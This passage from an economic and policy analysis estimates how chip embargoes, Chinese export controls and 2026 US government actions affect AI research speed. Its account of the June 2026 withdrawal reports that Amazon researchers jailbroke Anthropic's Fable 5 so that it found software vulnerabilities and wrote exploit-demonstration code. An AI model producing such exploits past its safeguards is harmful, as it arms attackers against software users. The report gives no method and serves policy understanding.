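If the sixfold gains would have arrived without new chips, an embargo would threaten only the remaining third of progress, and the first-year loss in the worked example would be about three and a half months.

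### Whether the algorithmic gains needed growing compute

That low figure is doubtful because labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. Anthropic's final training runs may have been small, but its total spending on compute has grown enormously since 2023, and part of that went to research. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The modest final runs he cites are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic could have made the same discoveries with a fixed stock of chips.

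Some methods also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might improve efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25. A lab limited to the smaller run would get only the 10% gain. Davidson thinks the effect on measured progress is small, because companies probably re-measure their algorithms every few months and the size of their runs changes little in between. That seems right for a short embargo, but labs would miss more of these gains over several years without bigger runs.

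Growth in chip sales slowed sharply after 2023, yet AI capabilities improved faster over roughly the same period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, and time horizons have grown 40% faster since October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

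That acceleration conflicts with the constant growth that Whitfill and colleagues based their rule on. A new method evidently sped up progress without a matching increase in how fast chip supply grew. But the sales figures are worldwide, and research compute at the leading labs may have grown faster than the total. The labs also needed a lot of compute to develop reasoning models, even if they did not need it to grow faster.

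A formula in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a compromise between the two positions:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Algorithmic progress takes both researchers with good ideas and compute to test them. In the worked example, the labs end the year with 46% of the compute they had planned. With the same staff, their algorithmic progress would by then have slowed to about 70% of the planned pace. Over the whole year, they would lose about a sixth of the planned progress, because the shortage starts small.

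The total delay is 4 to 5 months if it includes the loss from smaller training runs and algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues, solved for a sudden shock, give a delay of 6 or 7 months. A 90% cut in new supply that lasts a year therefore looks more likely to cause a delay of 4 to 7 months than one of 10. Chinese labs already work under chip limits, so their progress is a better test than any of these formulas.

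### When AI does the research

All these estimates assume that people do the research. If AI can do it too, losing chips might slow progress less, because a lab could compensate with better-chosen experiments. Tadepalli's formula implies that labs with 115 units of compute instead of 250 would need about 1.9 times the planned labour to keep algorithmic progress on course. Hiring that many experts in a year would be nearly impossible, but AI agents might do the equivalent work.

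There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

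The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the choice of benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

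Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes its cause. When AI makes researchers faster, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, which METR's comparison with training compute leaves out. When Tadepalli includes this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. An embargo would remove the part that came from the extra chips.

The same formula shows how AI researchers could make compute scarcer. Doubling research labour raises algorithmic progress by 46%. It also raises the value of each additional chip by 46%, because more good ideas are waiting to be tested. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers also need chips to run, so a lab under embargo would have to choose between running more AI researchers and running the experiments they propose.

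How much the extra labour helps depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli's formula makes the generous assumption that either can substitute for the other at any ratio. If only a large trial run can show whether a method works at scale, doubling the labour just produces more untested ideas. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 15% to 20%, because engineering is one part of the labour and labour is one input among several.

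In the most extreme scenario, which researchers call a software-only singularity, AI improves AI so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without new chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this scenario by assumption and say their model holds only until such a singularity begins. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, installed compute might be enough, and an embargo that began in 2027 could come too late to make much difference.

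Google DeepMind's experience gives less support to that idea. Its October 2026 safety report on the model *Gemini 4 Argon* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI had automated some components of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, as one would expect if compute were still the tighter limit.

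About seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, because AI could be doing a large share of the work while the problems get harder, so that the overall pace stays much the same. But a lab in that position would need research done by AI, and the chips to run it, just to maintain that pace.

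### One lab's pause and an industry-wide shock

Anthropic chose to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate of the effect from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

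*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the same delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since Anthropic may lose much of its position in the race in six weeks while the date at which the first lab reaches a dangerous capability hardly changes.

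The delay is so short partly because Anthropic continued its other research. It kept its chips, staff and best existing models, so it could spend the six weeks finding improvements for the postponed run. Its rivals also carried on as before.

The AI Futures Project expects rules that restrict research directly to slow progress much more. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The group estimates that if labs applied this wait to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

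*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. This result is not independent confirmation, since it comes from the same equations, but it shows how a restriction on research can, in that model, cause a delay longer than the restriction itself. Gould and Bostock's explanation for why the delay is not even longer is much the same as for the pretraining pause. Labs continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

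An embargo on chips would leave no such easy alternative. It would limit both experiments and final runs at every American lab at once, so no domestic rival could continue the work at the old pace. Labs could bid for one another's chips, but that would not reduce the overall shortage. An attack on a single company's data centre would be less disruptive than an embargo but more disruptive than Anthropic's pause, because the company would lose compute that Anthropic kept, while its competitors would lose nothing.

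## What export controls have done in practice

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022, and China has restricted exports of minerals used in chipmaking since 2023. The effects of these controls give some idea of what American labs could expect if they lost supplies they need.

### What a fair comparison would need

How far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones is a poor measure of what the chip controls did. Analysts usually use it because the ideal test would compare Chinese labs with similar labs that could buy any chip they wanted, and no such labs exist.

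There is hardly any record of the gap between American and Chinese AI labs from before the export controls. The first major rule came in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Epoch AI's data on the gap starts in 2023. Chinese labs might have trailed by several months even without the rule, because American labs had a head start.

American labs also benefit from the controls, because chips that China cannot use are available to others. After the latest American rule, Asian data centres started sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% in about four weeks, to $7.19, though other things may have contributed. If the controls speed up American labs as well as slowing Chinese ones, the gap between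 them overstates the harm to China.

Chinese labs can read American papers, copy American designs and train on American models' answers. The gap between American and Chinese models could therefore be small even if the controls have seriously harmed Chinese labs.

### American chip controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export control rules. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (early 2025) describes the first rounds, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers the latest.

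| Date | What the rule did | What Chinese companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales of chips such as the H100 and pulled American engineers out of advanced Chinese fabs | Buy the slower H800 |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to the H800 | Buy the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the limits |
| December 2024 | Banned sales of high-bandwidth memory | Use stockpiled memory |
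| January 2025 | Set up worldwide licensing (the AI Diffusion Rule) | The Trump administration never enforced it |
| November 2026 | Required licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Rent small amounts of compute, or use Chinese chips |

The controls have tightened and loosened several times. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, then allowed them again a few months later, and that December President Trump said China could buy the more powerful H200. These reversals make it hard to match any change in Chinese labs' models to a particular rule.

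The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese lab could use American chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre in another country. BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will give companies from China, or from other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) converts the limit to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which is far too few for a frontier project.

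Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), although in June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

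### Signs of harm

DeepSeek has acknowledged that limited access to chips significantly impedes its progress, according to Rhodium Group. The company has some reason to complain, but admitting the problem could put off customers and investors.

In November 2026, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so the loss would push its next major version from around January 2027 to mid-2027 or later, a serious delay on the scale used here.

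Six months is also within the 4 to 7 months estimated above for a year-long 90% cut in American labs' supply of new chips. The match is partly luck, because the two disruptions differ. Moonshot would lose chips it already uses, which is worse than not receiving new ones, and rented Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3, according to KIberblick. Moonshot might also find other compute, which would make the delay shorter than it fears.

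A second Chinese lab, Z.ai, has delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026. One of the people familiar with the matter partly blamed American labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new chip rule had only just taken effect and cannot explain a delay that began earlier, but the same person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai will now have less compute and be less able to distill American models, and outsiders will struggle to separate the two effects.

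### How Chinese labs adapted

Some of the adaptation was technical. DeepSeek found methods that made its models much cheaper to train and run, and in early 2025 it charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for access to a comparable reasoning model. Rhodium Group argues that such methods complement large amounts of compute rather than replace it, because American labs can also adopt them and then build larger models. DeepSeek published its methods, so the controls may have sped up American research a little.

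Chinese firms also made more of their own chips. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, the chipmaker SMIC has to print fine circuits with older equipment in several passes, which produces more defects. Rhodium cites a Financial Times report that SMIC raised the usable share of Huawei's Ascend AI chips from 20% to 40% in about a year. Despite this progress, SMIC was still throwing away most of these chips more than two years after the first controls.

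Huawei's processors also relied on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. The press reported the American ban on this memory six months before it took effect, which gave Huawei plenty of time to stockpile it. Meanwhile, Japan and the Netherlands let their companies continue servicing the machines in Chinese fabs.

Companies also got around the controls by renting chips. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Smuggling is harder to measure because sellers don't declare illegal sales. When BIS added the five countries to its licensing list, it cited the risk of diversion, in which chips sold to one country end up in another.

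In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and American labs do use it on their own models.

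Kimi K3's results partly fit the American account. The model was close to the leading American models on many tasks but far behind at exploiting software flaws. A distilled model learns mostly from what the stronger model will answer, so one would roughly expect it to be weak in an area that American labs restrict. But the evidence is thin, since NIST based Kimi K3's cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

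### The gap between Chinese and American models

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones have changed considerably over time. In July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in tests of front-end coding, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had upset earlier estimates of a 6-to-12-month lag. By 8 December, no Chinese model was among the top ten on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and the gap had grown from 4 points in January to 18.

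Part of that increase comes from changes to the test. Artificial Analysis had changed the index to give 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks for AI agents, and Chinese models do worse on both. But 6 of the 14 extra points came in just over a month, when the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

A lag in time is easier to interpret than a difference in points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a separate index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score matched one that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

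Other estimates of the lag are longer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about 8 months behind the frontier.

| Measure | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI's set of benchmarks, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
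| Raschka's calculation, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models | 93 days, or about 3 months |
| Intelligence Index, 8 December 2026 | MiniMax-M4 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points |

Percentages are a less useful measure of the gap between American and Chinese models. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% and called that the lowest on record. A gap of a few per cent on a test that both countries' models nearly pass could represent anything from a week to a year of research.

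Three to eight months is a reasonable range for the lag in public models. The lag in research may be longer, because American labs have stronger models that they have not released.

If the lag has stayed in roughly that range since 2023, Chinese models have improved about as fast as American ones despite far less compute. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American lab has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues, described above, show how surprising this is. They imply that a lab's time horizon rises with its research compute to the power of 0.885, so a 36-fold advantage should produce a time horizon 24 times as long:

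36^0.885 ≈ 24, which is about 4.6 doublings

At seven months per doubling, a lab with a thirty-sixth of the compute would be 32 months behind if it had to discover every method itself. If it could copy every new algorithm immediately and lacked only the compute for training, the exponent would be 0.454 and the lag would be about 16 months. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about five months, the lags would be 23 and 12 months, still longer than the 8 months measured for DeepSeek.

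The comparison is rough, partly because the 36-fold ratio covers all compute and American labs use much of theirs to serve customers. Still, either the equations overstate the value of compute or Chinese labs gain more than algorithms from copying. Distillation, for example, would pass on some of what the stronger model learned in an expensive training run.

Having many chips does not guarantee that a developer will be near the frontier. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Ergo, from Amazon, which owns a large share of the world's AI compute and faces no export ban. Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

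### China's mineral controls

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for antimony in 2024. In December 2024 it banned, in principle, exports to the United States of all three and of superhard materials such as industrial diamond. Exporters have also needed case-by-case licences for seven of the 17 rare earth metals since April 2025, and in October 2025 China announced controls on five more.

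The October rules also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended those rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for about a year. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions, but only by two months.

| Chinese measure | Position after November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
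| Ban on sales of dual-use goods to American military users | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods made with Chinese ones (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The dates come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the military ban remains, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April 2025 licence requirements do too. The seven metals that need licences include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in strong magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles.

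Gallium's price rose sharply outside China, but any effect on AI chips was too small to see in the world's total AI compute. China's ban on gallium exports to the United States was in force for about ten months of 2025, and the world's AI compute tripled that year.

This was an easy test, though, because the ban covered exports to the United States, while TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, which could still import Chinese gallium under licence. A Chinese refusal to supply Taiwanese and South Korean fabs would be far more dangerous, but it has not happened. The suspended October 2025 rules come closest, because they apply to products made in other countries as well as to American buyers.

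### What carries over to an American loss of supply

China lost access to fast chips over four years, often with months of warning. Its companies stockpiled them, bought slower ones and rented fast ones abroad. If a war closed Taiwan's fabs, American labs might have a few weeks' notice, and every other buyer would be short of new chips too.

Renting abroad would help American labs much less than it helped Moonshot. Only about 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is outside both the United States and China. If American labs rented all of that, they would add a quarter to what is already in the country, and they could do it only once. (American companies already own or rent some of it, so the true gain would be smaller.)

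Domestic production also offers limited relief. SMIC had strong state support and foreign engineers to service its machines, but it took years to make AI chips in quantity. American labs would have a better starting point in TSMC's Arizona fab, though they would still need somewhere to package its chips.

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier in large part by building on the work of the labs ahead of them. If American labs, which now lead, lost their chips, they would also have no stronger model to distil and fewer new results to borrow, at least until a Chinese lab overtook them. China's lag of three to eight months therefore understates the delay American labs would face.

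American labs, however, would start with far more installed compute than any Chinese lab has ever had. An embargo would not take that away, whereas the November rule may take away chips that Moonshot is using now. In a cut-off of a few months, this advantage probably matters more than having no one to copy. After a year or two, having no one to copy could well matter more, as existing chips age and the easier improvements run out.

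### Whether the controls invite retaliation

Critics of American export controls say the controls provoke China to retaliate with its own, and the timing supports this view. The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China on 2 December 2024, and China announced its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony the next day. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China announced its broadest rare-earth controls within two weeks, and the two governments suspended both measures that November. China had also borrowed the American method of applying controls to goods made in other countries, which, as Global Rift points out, the United States has long done with its chip rules.

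Other episodes fit this pattern less well. China introduced its first rare-earth licences in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so measures other than chip bans can also provoke mineral restrictions. On 24 November 2026, five days after the rule on overseas data centres took effect, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban by two months. A Chinese trade researcher quoted by Global Times called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill". The two governments were negotiating a wider trade deal, which gave Beijing a reason to hold back, and the short extension let it keep threatening to reinstate the ban.

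Supporters say the controls reduce the danger because they limit the AI that China's armed forces could use against the United States. Their best evidence is the trouble at Z.ai and Moonshot and the lead that American models had regained by December. Those models came out too early for the November rule to have affected them, so any credit belongs to the older controls, or to American labs' faster progress. Rhodium Group raised a further doubt in early 2025. If the aim is to buy time, the value of that time falls with every month that SMIC spends improving its own production. (Some analysts also think that cutting China off from Taiwan's chips makes the island a likelier target.)

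The record supports the critics on timing. China has repeatedly used its mineral controls soon after a new American measure. Without those measures, it might have used them later or less. But China dominated gallium and rare earths before the chip controls began, so it would have had that leverage without them.

So far China's retaliation has done very little harm to American AI research, while the chip controls have probably delayed Chinese labs by some months. This could change quickly. China's two suspensions end on 10 and 27 January 2027, and the 90-day period for overseas data centres to obtain American licences ends three weeks later.

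## What American political decisions have done to American AI research

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, until then aimed mostly at Chinese buyers, to make an American frontier lab withdraw its newest models. Other decisions have limited whom the labs can sell to, whom they can hire and where they can build. So far these measures have reduced the companies' sales and delayed their products, but there is much less evidence that they have harmed research.

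### The June 2026 withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, then began drafting an executive order on testing such models. An early version reportedly asked developers to share their models with the government up to 90 days before release. The White House withdrew that draft after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

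Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, cut the review to 30 days and made it voluntary. Agencies would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the review covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part. The order also specifies that it does not create mandatory licensing.

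A week later, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for cyber defence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | The White House withdraws the draft order with a 90-day review |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
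| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both; Anthropic shuts them off |
| 26 June | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI gives a few partners GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |

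The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, a person close to it said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off all of them.

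### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the technology locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks.

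In a letter the following Monday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick emphasized a different concern, that military intelligence users in hostile countries might use the models, according to UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*. The two reasons are compatible, since a jailbroken model would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed nothing dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could write the same exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order could not have withdrawn. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, an outside expert who reviewed the Amazon findings, was a little less dismissive. She told the Washington Examiner that the prompts produced test scripts that could be turned into working demonstrations of an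 attack (*Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*).

The order also did not apply to OpenAI's models, although they had shown comparable abilities. The Commerce Department's own agencies had tested Fable 5 and, days earlier, approved it for launch. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks. She added that export control was a poor tool for the purpose because it kept the models from allies who needed them for cyber defence.

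To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on its future models. According to the German broadcaster DW, he reserved the right to reimpose them.

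### What the withdrawal cost in research

Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its best models. Investors worried about more than those lost sales because the labs' valuations assume that customers around the world will buy their newest products, as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explains. If foreign customers came to expect sudden shutdowns, the labs would have less money for chips. Anthropic's spending on compute in the following quarter shows no sign that this happened.

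The effect on research came mainly through staff. Foreign employees could not use the two models, though they could still use Anthropic's older ones. The company also flew a senior technical team to Washington and assigned people to the new filter. Later it made an ongoing commitment to give the government dedicated teams and a significant amount of compute for joint testing and research.

Nobody has published an estimate of the delay, but it must have been small. Even if all research at Anthropic had stopped, one lab would have lost less than three weeks while its rivals carried on. Anthropic's American employees kept access, so a loss of a few days looks more likely.

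A permanent version of the order could do far more harm. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that applying it to every lab would make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them. Such an order was plausible. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that officials had already considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June order.

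### What a lasting ban on foreign researchers would cost

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. A ban would affect fewer people, because the figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, and export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens.

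Tadepalli's formula, introduced above, gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. If compute stayed fixed, a ban that removed half the research labour would slow algorithmic progress to 0.5^0.55, or 68%, of its normal pace. The delays below are again based on the assumption that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress.

| Research labour lost at every lab | Pace of algorithmic progress | Delay after one year |
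|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% of normal | 1.3 to 1.7 months |
| 50% | 68% | 2.3 to 3.0 months |
| 70% | 52% | 3.5 to 4.6 months |

Losing half the researchers for a year would therefore do less damage than losing 90% of new chips, which would probably set research back four to seven months. But the formula treats researchers as interchangeable, and a lab that lost the few people who understood its training methods could be set back much further than the formula predicts. Some of those who left might also join rivals abroad. However, foreign staff who were only banned from using certain models could still do other work, and AI agents might take over some of what they had been doing.

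Just Security argues for a narrower approach that defence contractors already use. Companies would screen people by how much harm they could do with their access, with the strictest checks for those who could copy a model's weights. This would still be slow for staff who need an export licence, because each licence covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. There is no general exception for Chinese nationals, which matters because 38% of the researchers publishing at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China.

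### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected to making this the normal process because doing so would keep the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. It called the limited launch a short-term step towards wider availability, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

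The approval came 12 days later. The arrangement delayed sales but did not restrict OpenAI's own research. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. The second effect is more plausible, because a foreign customer who cannot get an American model may buy a Chinese one within days, long before any lost revenue reduces the lab's research.

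Critics from different political camps consider the voluntary system a form of licensing. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as involuntary preapproval. Two months later, Adam Conner made a similar case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI had formally volunteered, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that did not cooperate.

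The administration reportedly completed its review framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether developers could share their models with foreign governments. Some secrecy is useful, because publishing the hacking tests might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass them. But Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and publish a simple threshold of computing power or capability, as they do for chips. Developers would then know when to expect a review.

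The order's legal basis is weak enough that a future company might fight a similar one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the Commerce Department's authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay in the Harvard Law Review found that the export rules fit the situation poorly, since a foreigner who queries a model on an American server receives an answer but the model stays on the server. The administration had also dropped the classification that would have covered model weights. According to War on the Rocks, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every possible source of authority.

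Conner's description seems right for the release of the most powerful models, since two labs in one month needed the government's agreement before selling to the public. It does not yet fit research, because a lab can train a model and use it in-house without asking. The America First Policy Institute wants to change that by having developers disclose any system above the capability threshold, at any stage of development. Disclosure alone would take little time, but it would give officials a chance to object before a lab used the system to build its successor. As described above, the AI Futures Project expects waiting periods at that stage to delay progress by months.

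### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early March 2026, before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted its business with the armed forces and their contractors. The two sides had disagreed over a contract and over whether the military could use Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

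In court, government lawyers emphasised the risk of sabotage, arguing that Anthropic could insert a backdoor or a switch to disable its models because it controls how they are built. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California found that Anthropic was likely to win and called the government's conduct "Orwellian". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, the Pentagon conceded that it had skipped the required step of telling Congress what milder measures it had considered.

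Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the designation, but it covered only one of the two laws the Pentagon had used. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case, and the government appealed Lin's order. The two sides were still litigating in August, five months after the designation.

Anthropic's direct loss was in military sales, and it was only partial. US officials said in June that the Pentagon was still using the company's most advanced models. No delay to Anthropic's research is publicly known, and it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three months after the designation.

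A broader designation could have been much more serious. Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, and the largest cloud companies also sell to the armed forces. If the government had made them choose between Anthropic and their military contracts, Anthropic could have lost access to the chips it rents as well as customers. It would then have been short of compute, like a lab whose data centre had been attacked, except that rivals could have rented the chips.

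### Visas and students

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The administration argued that companies had abused the programme to replace Americans with cheaper workers. Critics replied that the fee would also keep out the rare specialists the programme was meant to attract.

The $100,000 fee is small for a frontier lab. It is roughly the price of three H100 chips and far less than the lab pays a leading researcher. The fee also applied mainly to applicants abroad, so a lab could still hire a foreign graduate already in the country on a student visa without paying it. Universities and young companies have more reason to worry, since a university may pay a postdoctoral researcher less than $100,000 a year.

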